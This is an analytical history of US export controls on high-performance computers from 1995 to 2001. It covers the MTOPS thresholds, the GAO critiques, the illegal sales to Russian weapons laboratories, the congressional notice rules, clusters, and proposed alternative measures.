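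Two of these numbers match the Stanford findings. The limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers in Tier 3 is where the first group of military uses began. Goodman and colleagues had said that a threshold of 7,000 would leave unprotected very few of the uses that a threshold of 4,000 would have protected. The Tier 2 limit of 10,000 is where the second group began, although the study did not propose different limits for different countries.

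The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers is harder to explain. It was less than half the speed that the study called uncontrollable. When GAO asked the officials responsible how they had arrived at it, they could neither explain it nor produce documents. It may have come from the 2,000 MTOPS threshold that the government had sought from Japan in 1993. A low limit can also reasonably be defended, because it can make an honest seller stop and ask about the buyer even if a dishonest one can get round it. Goodman and colleagues had allowed that a threshold might serve mainly to trigger a closer look, but they were writing about a range of 4,200 to 5,000.

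The split limit also gave exporters the new job of deciding whether a buyer was civilian, which determined whether a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS needed a licence. They sometimes had to decide without information that only the government held. Within two years there were illegal sales to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for HPC exports in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. Over the same period, HPC exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330, even though the later count left out computers between 1,500 and 2,000 MTOPS. GAO cautioned that the new rule might not account for all the change. Computers were also getting faster and cheaper, so a growing number of ordinary products crossed 2,000 MTOPS each year.

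Under the study's forecast, the 7,000 limit would be out of date by 1997. The study had called for a review at least every twelve months for this reason. The next study appeared in April 1998.

### The quarrel over the evidence

GAO mainly criticized the administration for relying on the Stanford study, which it said lacked sufficient evidence. The study described what made computers hard to control, but did not show that control had failed or calculate what better control would cost. Its cut-offs were also vague. For example, it put the number of units a company might be able to track at 200 to several thousand. GAO also asked government agencies whether any country of concern had secretly upgraded an exported American computer past the limit, and the agencies offered no evidence that one had.

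This was a fair criticism of the lower bound, which rested on judgement about markets rather than on recorded diversions. But the lack of recorded cases is limited evidence that no machines were diverted, because American embassy officials had carried out only 20 checks on exported computers in three years, and a check normally established that the machine was present, not how it was being used.

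A related dispute concerned what "available" means. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report with the same short title, looked for foreign companies that could supply Tier 3 countries with machines above 2,000 MTOPS. It found very few, so foreign availability was low by the definition in US law. Subsidiaries of American firms dominated overseas sales, only one German company reported sales to Tier 3, and American manufacturers knew of no sale there that they had lost to a foreign rival.

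The Commerce Department replied that this was a Cold War view. It said the test was whether a buyer could get the computer anywhere in the world, including an American one bought through several intermediaries. This is close to the difference between F and U in the Stanford test. GAO had good evidence that F was low, but the Stanford study had never claimed otherwise, and its lower bound depended on U. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States helped to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. If so, loosening controls could create some of the foreign availability used to justify loosening them further.

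GAO's second objection was that nobody had assessed the threat country by country. The government had asked Goodman and colleagues to examine what countries of concern could do with HPCs, but they mostly described American uses. Goodman told the auditors that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. The Defense Department said it had considered the risks in 1995 but produced no documents showing how. A former official said nobody had asked the department for a threat assessment. GAO's account is incomplete because the National Security Council refused to show it the analysis used in the final decision.

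The Energy Department did not finish its assessment of high-performance computers' use in nuclear weapons work until June 1998, two and a half years after the rule. It concluded that the computers could help China's programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan might make better use of machines rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS than before, because their underground tests that May gave them data for checking their simulations.

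These findings would not necessarily have changed the threshold. The range that mattered for India and Pakistan lay entirely below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and computers up to that level were uncontrollable according to the Stanford study. If the study was right, a computer limit could do little about a real danger, but if GAO was right to doubt it, the government had given up a useful control. A threat assessment could not settle this without better evidence on the lower bound.

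Goodman and colleagues had acknowledged weaknesses in their study. They had about three months to do it. They reviewed some 700 Defense Department uses but could interview the people behind only a small fraction of them, and the department's databases recorded the computers people had or wanted, not the minimum they needed. They warned that the answers they got were partly subjective, that scientists in countries with poor equipment might have developed methods that needed less computing, and that some workstation models might become uncontrollable after one year instead of two. Most of these weaknesses would make the case for controls look stronger than it was, because they would overstate what military users needed or understate what anyone could buy. GAO, however, doubted that the machines were really beyond control, which, if correct, would mean the study had made the case for controls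 look weaker than it was.

### The verdict of 1998

In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman and Wolcott, now with Patrick Homer, applied the same three premises again. They concluded that hardware controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had many military uses, but it was difficult to find one that met all three premises strongly: the use had to be extremely important, likely to be pursued successfully by a country of concern, and severely held back by a lack of controllable computers.

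When the Bureau of Export Administration announced the study, it said the 1995 forecast had proved correct because computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997. But Goodman and colleagues had made a much harder forecast, that machines of about 7,500 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by then. GAO's export figures don't settle whether they were right. About 85 per cent of the HPCs exported between January 1996 and September 1997 were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. Those were ratings at delivery, though, and the forecast was about what an owner could turn a machine into afterwards.

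The 1998 study discussed a proposed licensing change to deal with upgrades. Officials would judge each computer by the highest rating it could reach, not by its configuration when it left the factory. A two-processor machine with 34 empty slots would then count as a 36-processor machine. According to GAO, the study presented this as a way to remove the worry about upgrades made without the seller's knowledge. The change would also have subjected many more small, ordinary machines to the limit.

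## Unlicensed sales and the response of Congress, 1997–1998

The 1996 rule left exporters to decide whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian, and officials saw few sales in advance. GAO found that almost 96 per cent of high-performance computer exports over two years had no individual licence. The unlicensed exports between January 1996 and September 1997 included 77 machines for China and 19 for India.

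Exporters also had to report who received each machine, and some of these reports were nearly useless. One company passed on statements from its resellers instead of from the final users, and listed "resale" as the end use of several computers.

### Russia's weapons laboratories

In September 1996 Silicon Graphics shipped four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main centres for designing nuclear warheads. Two had eight processors and two had four, but according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, each could reach about 4,400 MTOPS with more processors. The sale became public in January 1997, when Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, boasted to the press that his laboratories would use the machines to simulate nuclear explosions.

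The customer had said that it wanted to model radioactive water pollution, the atmosphere and the safety of nuclear power plants. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had relied on these statements and believed it needed no licence. The name on the order was the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, and the company's chairman, Ed McCracken, said his staff had been naive not to know what this was. His staff could have found out easily. Johnston (1998) pointed out in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that a 1995 Commerce Department handbook listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design centre, and that the institute's own website described its work on nuclear explosives.

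IBM's Russian subsidiary knew that its customer was Arzamas-16, Russia's other main warhead laboratory. According to the Justice Department's account in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), IBM applied in February 1996 for a licence to export one RS/6000 computer to the laboratory from Germany, and the German government refused in May. At about the same time, the subsidiary began talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's purchasing agent, about a network of RS/6000 computers joined by a fast switch. It arranged for laboratory staff to inspect a similar network at a Japanese government site.

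In September the subsidiary sold 16 computers and two switches to Ofort for about $1.5 million. The equipment reached Arzamas-16 by truck in early October, shortly before the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not license the original machine. Ofort ordered a seventeenth computer in November, for about $600,000. Miller (1998) reported in the Washington Post that the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters the computers were for oil-field research.

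Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* put the combined capability of the clustered IBM computers at about 10,000 MTOPS, which was above the limit even for civilian buyers. The sale was illegal because IBM's subsidiary had reason to believe that the laboratory would use the computers in nuclear weapons work. Russia declined to return them and claimed that American negotiators had promised it supercomputers if it signed the nuclear test ban, which the Clinton administration denied. In September 1999 the two governments announced that the 16 machines had been moved to a civilian computing centre.

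### Chinese institutes

Some Chinese buyers did not fit the rule's division between civilian and military. In spring 1996 Silicon Graphics sold a computer to the Chinese Academy of Sciences without a licence. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* objected that the Academy helped develop long-range missiles. But the Academy also did civilian research, and Johnston noted that electronic firewalls made it hard for outsiders to tell what each of its computers was used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security later charged Silicon Graphics over exports to several countries, but not over this sale.

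Sun Microsystems sold a server rated at about 2,700 MTOPS, which a civilian institute could have bought legally. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?*, a Hong Kong firm bought the server, a sale that required no licence, and resold it to what William Reinsch of the Commerce Department described as a scientific institute near Beijing. In June 1997 American officials determined that the server was at a military institute in Changsha that offered courses in missile and rocket technology. According to a charging letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Sun's Hong Kong subsidiary had caused investigators to receive a statement that the computer was for "city electricity".

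China agreed to send the computer back, and Reinsch said that its discovery "shows that the system works". The Washington Examiner's *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* replied that officials had looked for the machine only because congressional committees asked them to. If so, the episode is weak evidence that routine enforcement worked.

Johnston also describes a June 1997 report that China had acquired hundreds of computers above the limit by buying them at about 1,900 MTOPS and adding processor boards. The Stanford study had warned about this kind of upgrade, though the agencies that GAO questioned had no evidence of it.

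IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid $8.5 million in criminal fines and $171,000 in civil penalties, roughly four times what it had charged for the computers. The other cases took much longer. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felonies about six years after its shipments to Russia. It agreed to pay $1 million, plus a civil penalty of $182,000 that also covered sales to Israel's defence ministry. Sun and two subsidiaries paid $291,000 to settle charges over the Changsha sale, a sale to the Egyptian army, and a series of broken licence conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003). The Hong Kong reseller paid $22,000. The government also imposed export bans of varying scope on all three manufacturers, but suspended the bans.

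### What Congress required

Congress added new controls on computer exports before the prosecutions. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997) reports that on 27 October 1997 the New York Times revealed the sale of the 16 IBM computers and said that a grand jury was investigating. Three weeks later President Clinton signed the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998, which contained the new controls. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat, had proposed them.

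The act kept the government's licence limits but required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any Tier 3 buyer a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object. If any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. In practice the notices covered civilian sales of computers rated up to 7,000 MTOPS, since sales of faster machines and sales to military buyers already needed licences. The procedure took effect on 3 February with a rule in the Federal Register (1998).

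The Commerce Department also had to carry out a post-shipment check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a Tier 3 country, whether or not the sale had needed a licence. It could skip a check only if it explained why.

The president could still raise the notice level, but he had to send Congress a report and then wait 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of comparable computers from other countries, their possible military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. Removing a country from Tier 3 required 120 days' notice.

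These terms reflected distrust of the administration as well as of exporters. Spence had complained that it relaxed the controls in 1995 without giving Congress a chance to review the decision. Critics also thought the government was too close to the companies it regulated. McCracken had endorsed Clinton in August 1996, a month before his company shipped the computers to Chelyabinsk-70, and later became a candidate for commerce secretary. None of this shows that he received a favour, and his company came under criminal investigation. But Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project called it a "dishonor system" to let sellers decide whether the sales they profited from needed a licence, as the administration had done.

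The administration opposed the provisions. Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, warned that the notices could create "a bureaucratic logjam" and threatened a veto, a threat the White House later withdrew. His warning was hard to reconcile with Reinsch's testimony that American companies were exporting about two affected computers a week. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* set the two statements side by side.

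A better argument against the law was that the workload would grow. The law set the threshold at 2,000 MTOPS while computers kept getting faster, so each year more ordinary business machines would need notices. Reinsch said that checks on computers above that speed would continue "in perpetuity". The United States also increasingly disagreed with its partners. In 1998, it and Britain were the only members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to object when others proposed lifting controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers*, the Commerce Department's review of that year's controls. The other 31 members supported the change.

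### What the notices and checks caught

In fiscal 1998, which included the first eight months of the notice procedure, the Commerce Department decided at least 11 licence cases that began as notices and drew an objection from an agency. It approved eight, worth $1.5 million, and refused three, worth $1 million. Those three were half of the HPC licences it refused that year.

At Reinsch's earlier figure of two sales a week, exporters would have filed about 70 notices in those eight months, and roughly one in six would have led to a licence decision. The true proportion was probably lower, because the number of computers above 2,000 MTOPS was rising quickly. The three refusals are a small but real result, though they don't show that the other sales were safe or that the rejected buyers would have misused the computers.

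The procedure was well suited to a case like Silicon Graphics'. The company would have had to name its customer, and officials who knew that the institute was a weapons laboratory could have stopped the shipment. An honest exporter faced a ten-day delay, which seems a small burden. But the procedure relied on accurate notices. IBM's subsidiary was already hiding the destination from its own headquarters, so it might have hidden it from the government too. The Sun server reached China through a reseller in Hong Kong. The law covered re-exports, but enforcing it depended on the reseller reporting the sale and naming the right buyer.

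Some exporters gave no notice. The charges against Silicon Graphics include shipments to China and the United Arab Emirates in October 1998, eight months after the rule took effect. Each involved one Origin 2000 "Deskside" computer. Industry complained that the law treated business equipment of this kind as supercomputers, though filing a notice for one was not difficult.

Commerce Department teams made post-shipment checks at 19 HPC sites in 1997, in addition to the few checks by embassy staff, but China had not allowed any such checks. In January 1998, the Republican majority of a Senate subcommittee complained in a report that no supercomputer sent to China had been checked before or after export. In June, China reportedly agreed to allow checks.

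Inspectors visiting the declared address could have discovered that Sun's server was missing. A visit to Chelyabinsk-70 would have revealed much less, because the computers were where Silicon Graphics had sent them. Officials at the US weapons laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal what a computer was doing, and that the inspectors had no special training in computers. Experts could examine a machine's internal records, but this would be expensive and intrusive.

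In January 1998, the Commerce Department drafted rules that would let buyers report on their own use of the machines. Computer executives objected to imposing American paperwork on foreign customers, and Milhollin complained that the department was treating supercomputers "like blenders and fishing rods".

### Six months in a fast market

The 180-day wait to change the notice level was harder to defend than the notices. A Sun executive had told Congress in 1994 that his company's products had an average life of 18 months. Getting a Tier 3 licence routinely took more than 90 days, or a sixth of that life. The wait to change the notice level took a third, and it began only after officials had studied the market, agreed on a new level and written their report.

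The first increase shows the problem with the waiting period. On 26 July 1999 Clinton reported to Congress that he would raise the notice level from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. The wait did not apply to the licence limit for civilian buyers, which a rule in the Federal Register (1999) raised from 7,000 to 12,300 within days. But exporters had to keep sending notices for machines above 2,000 MTOPS until the new notice level took effect in late January 2000. On 1 February, about ten days later, Clinton announced that he would raise the notice level again, to 12,500.

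Officials had tried to allow for the delay. According to GAO, they based the 6,500 MTOPS limit on computers with four and eight Intel Pentium processors they expected to be on sale in July 2000. But before those machines were due, the administration decided that the limit was too low. The next increase also had to wait six months. On 30 August 2000, soon after that increase took effect, Clinton sent Congress a report proposing a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, which was scheduled to take effect on 26 February 2001 (Federal Register 2000).

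The delay did give Congress time to examine the administration's reasoning and object, but exporters had to wait even when Congress did nothing. In November 1999, while the first increase was pending, GAO reported that the president had not made the legally required assessment of how military uses of the faster computers would affect American security, but the increase still took effect.

Computer exporters supported a bill to shorten the 180-day wait, but the chair of a U.S. Senate hearing noted that the bill worried officials responsible for security controls. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in the defence authorization act of 30 October 2000, the last amendment listed in the statutory text of *Export Controls on High Performance Computers*. By then the 28,000 MTOPS level was two months into its 180-day wait.

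## Mass-market chips and clusters, 1999–2001

The limits rose so often after 1999 because the Clinton administration had tied them to microprocessors that were not yet on sale. It announced four changes between July 1999 and January 2001. For the first three, officials asked manufacturers which chips they expected to release over the next six months or a year, and chose limits to suit the machines that would use them. They based the fourth on a forecast of what foreign users could build by linking ordinary computers.

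| Announced | Tier 2 licence limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 licence limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Forecast behind the Tier 3 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 10,000 to 20,000 | 7,000 to 12,300 | Eight-processor Intel computers by July 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 to 33,000 | 12,300 to 20,000 | Mass-market processors due within six months |
| August 2000 | 33,000 to 45,000 | 20,000 to 28,000 | Eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001 |
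| January 2001 | 45,000 to no limit | 28,000 to 85,000 | Clusters that users could build by the end of 2001 |

### Limits set by the next chip

GAO's November 1999 report gives the manufacturers' forecasts behind the July 1999 change in the limits. Intel expected to sell a 750-megahertz Pentium III Xeon, a server chip, by July 2000. One such chip would be rated at 1,750 MTOPS. This fits the CTP formula if the chip counts as two computing elements of 1,000 MTOPS each, with the second discounted to 750. Each further chip then adds 1,500, so a computer with four chips would be rated at 6,250 and one with eight at 12,250. The new limits were 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones, which put the civilian limit less than half of one per cent above the eight-chip rating.

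According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that his department had refused automatic indexing of this kind and insisted on a separate limit for military buyers. But a limit set 50 MTOPS above Intel's next server is hard to distinguish from an indexed one. The White House could also predict the next increase. Its chief of staff, John Podesta, said in July 1999 that the Tier 2 limit would probably rise to between 32,000 and 36,000 MTOPS after a review in six months, and it rose to 33,000 in February 2000.

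GAO describes the forecast behind the February change only as industry information on processors due within six months. Officials may have had in mind an Intel chip code-named Willamette. According to manufacturers' figures from October 1999, it would rate 2,667 MTOPS alone and 5,000 in a pair, and Intel planned eventually to put it in computers with four and eight processors. By the same formula, eight of the chips would rate about 19,000 MTOPS, just below the new civilian limit of 20,000. This is a guess, but it fits what the officials did before and afterwards.

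The August 2000 change is the best documented because GAO published a study of it that December. The fastest mass-market microprocessor then on sale rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, about the same as whole computers that exporters had recently had to report. The computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS that the government approved for Tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999 averaged 3,568. Manufacturers expected a chip of 6,100 MTOPS in the autumn, and a computer with four of these would rate about 24,000. They also expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. The administration added a small margin and chose 28,000.

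The 26,000-MTOPS limit was too low for a computer with eight of the new 6,100-MTOPS chips, which would together rate nearly 49,000. It allowed for four of the new chips or eight slower ones. As soon as a manufacturer put eight of the new chips in one computer, the government would have to raise the limit again or start requiring a license for that computer. The rule in the Federal Register repeated a promise to review the limits every six months.

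The August change also ended the separate limit for military buyers in Tier 3, which Hamre had defended a year earlier. Exporters could now sell a Chinese military laboratory any computer they could sell a Chinese bank without a licence, unless they had reason to connect the sale with nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

### The Power Mac G4

Home computers crossed one of the older limits in autumn 1999. When Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, co-founder Steve Jobs said the US government classed it as a supercomputer and barred its export to more than 50 countries. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer while the narrator called Pentium PCs "harmless". Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* repeats the story of the ban and says it ended when the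 limit rose in January 2000.

This is partly true. GAO's table rates the 400-megahertz Motorola G4 processor at 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 at which exporters to Tier 3 still had to notify the Commerce Department. But Apple could sell to civilian buyers in those 50 or so countries after giving notice and waiting ten days for objections. It needed a licence to sell to military buyers there, and could expect routine refusal only in Tier 4. The Commerce Department controlled the Mac as a dual-use product, not a munition.

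The advertisement was narrowly right about the Pentium, since Intel's fastest Pentium III then rated 1,710 MTOPS. AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon, also a chip for ordinary personal computers, rated 2,130 and exceeded the limit, as the G4 did. Both chips fell below the limit again when it rose to 6,500 in January 2000. Apple's "ban" was therefore a short period of extra paperwork, but it applied to a single-processor desktop computer under a limit that Congress had written into law only two years earlier.

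### Were these machines beyond control?

The administration justified each increase by saying that nobody could control computers sold in such numbers. GAO was not convinced that this was true of the larger machines. It pointed out that manufacturers had introduced computers with eight Pentium processors only in the summer of 1999. The Defense Department said companies would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions, but an industry study the department had used forecast about 550,000 four-processor systems and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor systems for 2000. Most would go to American buyers and to allies with their own export controls. According to three of the largest sellers, a customer who wanted to add a Pentium III to an eight-processor machine also had to go back to the company, because the chip needed modification first.

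The sales figures give GAO's argument little support, because even the most confident companies in the Stanford study could track only several thousand installations, far fewer than 200,000. The point about modifications is stronger. The Stanford researchers worried about upgrades that the manufacturer never heard about, but in this case the customer would at least contact the manufacturer.

In 1995, a Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues forecast that machines of more than 16,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable before the end of the decade. The licence limit for civilian buyers passed that figure in February 2000, so the government's judgement nearly matched the forecast's timing. But the study counted machines as uncontrollable two years after they first shipped, while the administration did so at around the time they went on sale. The fastest eight-processor Intel computer on sale in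 October 1999 was rated at 8,983 MTOPS. The forecast also covered much bigger servers, with dozens of processors, which GAO's table leaves out. The official limits are therefore consistent with the forecast but don't confirm it.

The forecast gave little weight to clusters and was much too low for them. By May 1999, four years after the study, users had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy.

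### How a cluster works

A cluster needs computers, a network, and software that lets the computers share a job. A program splits the problem into parts and sends one part to each computer. The computers work at the same time, exchange any results they need from each other, and return their answers to be combined. GAO's December 2000 study includes pictures of a cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at the Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, both built from readily available parts such as personal computers.

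The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory reported in February 2000 that building an effective cluster had become much easier than three years earlier. Linking the machines added 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. The system software that foreign laboratories had once found hard to reproduce was now widely available. Users could download the Linux operating system for free, and universities around the world taught students to write programs for parallel machines.

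Export controls did not account for clusters, because the CTP rules rated each computer on a network separately. If a laboratory bought 41 personal computers, each with a Pentium III rated at 1,710 MTOPS, their ratings would add up to about 70,000 MTOPS. But in late 1999, each computer was too slow to require even a notice.

How much work the 41 computers can do depends on the problem. A cluster is well suited to searching for an encryption key, because each machine can try its own share of the keys without communicating until one succeeds. A weather forecast is harder because, if each computer handles one region, it needs new figures from the neighbouring regions after every step, and a fast processor may spend much of its time waiting for a slow network. In some problems every step depends on the one before, so extra computers do not help.

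At a March 2001 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, GAO analyst Jeffrey Phillips said that researchers could wait longer for a cluster's results, but a military command system needed its answers at once (*High Performance Computer Export Controls*, 2001). A limit on individual computers could therefore still hinder some uses. The President's August 2000 report accepted that a small number of applications still required traditional machines, but it did not name them.

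Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in many countries, including China and India, knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder. At a busy computing centre, this means scheduling hundreds of separate problems and moving data between the computers, their disks, the network and the archive. A supercomputer manufacturer sold software that did this automatically. Without it, the staff of a home-made cluster had to do it by hand. Livermore officials thought this would be less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap and plentiful.

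### The study of December 2000

GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they dealt with computers one at a time. It cited the 70,000-MTOPS clusters, which had two and a half times the performance allowed by the new 28,000 limit. A Commerce Department advisory committee had reported these clusters in May 1999, and Livermore had confirmed them the following February. In his reports of February and August 2000, the President discussed clustering in general terms but did not say how powerful clusters had become, and officials did not account for clusters when setting the limits.

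GAO itself warned that figures like 70,000, which multiply one computer's rating by the number of computers, overstate a cluster's performance because they ignore the time the computers spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. It also quoted Livermore's estimate that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that comparison was between systems with the same rating, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster did at most about the work of a 23,000-MTOPS computer, which is slightly below the August limit of 28,000. The limit was then not far from what clusters could do, at least on problems that required much communication between computers.

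The study also criticized the rating itself. Officials, manufacturers and academics had met in December 1997, under the Defense Department's auspices, to decide whether MTOPS was still an adequate measure. They found that it was adequate for a single computing element, but that a computer's true performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, and they expected the discrepancy to grow. By 2000, experts in government and industry told GAO that the measure was no longer valid, mainly because it depended so heavily on a chip's clock speed. The six-monthly adjustments to the limit could be smaller than this error. The August adjustment multiplied the limit by only 1.4.

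GAO also examined whether the President had reported on all potential military uses of computers at the new level, as the law required. The August report mentioned 22. The officials' source, the 1998 study by Goodman and colleagues, listed 172 run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The responsible Defense Department agency had selected three of the study's ten categories and said it lacked the resources to do its own review.

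This clearly failed to meet the law's requirement, but a full list might not have changed the decision. Of the 172 uses, 125 ran on computers of 20,000 MTOPS or less, which civilian buyers could already obtain without a licence. The remaining 47 were more relevant to the August change. Even for these, the list recorded the computer used, not the slowest one that would have been adequate, and the 1998 study had warned against reading it as a set of minimum requirements. A full list also would not have shown which countries could use the extra speed, a question the government had still not studied.

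GAO recommended that a panel of experts examine the alternatives and that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures the United States might need if its adversaries got better computers anyway. The Energy Department supported the panel. Commerce and Defense generally accepted the findings about clusters and MTOPS but rejected both recommendations. Commerce said a panel would be counterproductive because the agencies were already examining the subject together and experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, were also studying it. GAO asked both departments for evidence of the joint review and received none. It also noted that the institute's project was about a new international agreement, not the costs and feasibility of different computer controls.

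Commerce replied that the best countermeasure was to ensure that American forces kept their access to advanced computers. The Defense Department said it assessed foreign threats continuously. It also defended the President's reports, arguing that military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and that almost any machine could handle many of them. This argument has some merit, because if military work is spread evenly across the whole range of speeds, a longer list of uses won't reveal a natural place for the limit. But it also undercuts the case for having a limit at all, which the department did not acknowledge in its reply.

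### From 28,000 to 85,000

On 10 January 2001, ten days before he left office, President Clinton raised the Tier 3 limit to 85,000 MTOPS and merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, which ended licensing for most of the world. According to Wagner, in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, the administration said it would have preferred to remove most hardware controls but recognised that its successor would need time to consider this. Manufacturers had long complained about Tier 2. A later edition of the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* quotes Sun Microsystems as saying that the government approved most Tier 2 licences, but after long delays and with complicated conditions.

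The new Tier 3 limit was three times the old one because officials now counted clusters, not because any chip had tripled in speed since August. Westin (2001), in *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, GAO's statement to the March hearing, explains that the Defense Department had projected how much computing power foreign users could get from clusters at the end of 2001. This answered one of GAO's complaints but created a new problem. Tier 3 buyers could now import an 85,000 MTOPS computer almost a year before the department projected they could build a cluster with the same rating. The computer would also be easier to run than a cluster and would suit more problems. Westin added that computers below the new limit could run all but four of the 194 military applications in the 1998 study.

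The change would also make the notice procedure pointless, because from 20 March the notice level and the licence limit would be the same. According to Westin, who gave the most complete figures, exporters filed 3,764 notices between February 1998 and September 2000. Officials required a licence application in 204 cases, or about one in eighteen. They approved 39 of these with conditions, refused 12, and returned 153 without approval, some because of worries about the buyer and others for incomplete paperwork. Commerce and Defense officials thought the notices were of little use because the numbers were so small. Westin replied that nobody could tell, because nobody had assessed what harm the blocked sales might have done.

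### The Senate hearing

The three senators who attended the hearing on 15 March 2001 disagreed about how much limits on computer exports could still achieve. Fred Thompson, the Tennessee Republican who chaired it, accepted that every country might eventually get powerful computers, but thought it worth slowing some of them down. If control was hopeless, he asked, why not sell to Saddam Hussein as well? He also doubted that the industry had much to lose, since Tier 3 countries accounted for less than a tenth of its foreign sales of high-performance computers. He complained that the government was "flying blind" because it had raised the limit for military buyers from 2,000 to 85,000 in about a year without studying the consequences.

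Susan Collins of Maine objected that the limits had followed the American industry's plans for new processors, not the equipment that foreign competitors sold. Phillips confirmed that officials had worked this way until the January change. They had wanted to avoid lagging behind the market.

Robert Bennett of Utah was more sympathetic to the manufacturers. He said that companies in France, Japan, Germany and China made chips as powerful as some that the United States had tried to control, and that a firm shut out of one market might lose others to those rivals. He cited Hamre, who had left the Defense Department and now feared that strict controls would one day force the department to buy from foreign suppliers. Colin Powell, the new secretary of state, had said something similar about these computers in January: "if we don't sell them, somebody else will". The evidence at the hearing did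 not show that this was already happening in 2001. Phillips said that American companies still led the market, and that Japan, the nearest competitor, had reported no sales of such computers to Tier 3 countries for several years. But Bennett and Hamre were mostly talking about future risks, which past sales can't rule out.

Bennett also read out a six-week-old press release from Juno Online Services, an internet provider. Juno claimed that its free subscribers' computers would together be the world's fastest supercomputer if they all worked on one problem while their screen savers were running. Bennett suggested that a foreign government might buy time on such a system without any machine crossing a border. Limits on the speed of exported computers could not have prevented this. But the press release was weak evidence, because Juno had not yet built the system. Home computers on telephone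 lines would also suit only problems that divide into independent parts, and a weapons laboratory would have to trust its calculations to thousands of strangers' machines.

The senators also discussed the allies, whose position had reversed. The United States had opposed a Wassenaar limit of 4,000 MTOPS in 1998. In December 2000 it persuaded the members to adopt a limit of 28,000, and at about the same time it told them it was raising its own to 85,000. Thompson, who had met allied officials the year before, said they thought the Americans hypocritical for demanding strict joint controls while loosening their own for commercial advantage.

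All three senators wanted more study of the kind GAO had proposed. Bennett added that the study would have to be continuous, because conclusions reached in July would be obsolete by October. But Thompson believed Congress had only until the following day to act under the new 60-day review period.

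## What replaced the MTOPS limits after 2001

By spring 2001, hardly anyone in government or industry still defended MTOPS as a rating, but there was no agreed replacement. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) had collected twelve ideas from weapons laboratories, manufacturers and government departments. GAO had tested none of them and warned that most would not address clusters.

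### The alternatives and their problems

The simplest idea was to count processors. A computer with eight or more, for example, would need a licence for export to Tier 3 countries. Exporters would not have to calculate ratings, and officials would not have to change the limit whenever chips got faster. But members of a Commerce Department advisory committee said that the industry had no agreed definition of a processor, and that unusually fast single processors would need special rules. A fixed count would also have let the permitted speed rise with every new chip, regardless of what weapons designers could do with that speed.

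The committee briefly considered electrical power. Japan judged the environmental effects of computers by a measure that combined watts per MTOPS with the size of the case. The committee rejected this measure because two equally fast computers could score differently just because their cases, power supplies and disk drives differed.

A standard test program, or benchmark, would have measured a computer's performance on real work instead of its theoretical peak. The committee looked at Linpack, which times a computer as it solves a large set of equations. But the result depends partly on the operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the customer will use. Some manufacturers also said that the industry would never agree on a benchmark, and that designers would find ways around any that the government chose. The committee still thought Linpack was worth studying for machines of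 around 100,000 MTOPS.

Sandia, a weapons laboratory, suggested tying the limit to sales. Every six months the Commerce Department would identify the American microprocessors that had entered mass production and set the limit at some multiple of one chip's performance. A manufacturer might first have to sell 100 or 500 units of a model in the United States to show that it was an ordinary commercial product. Experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable or that the government could keep up with the market. One official objected, correctly, that the method took no account of national security, but the Clinton administration was already basing its limits on the chips that manufacturers expected to sell next.

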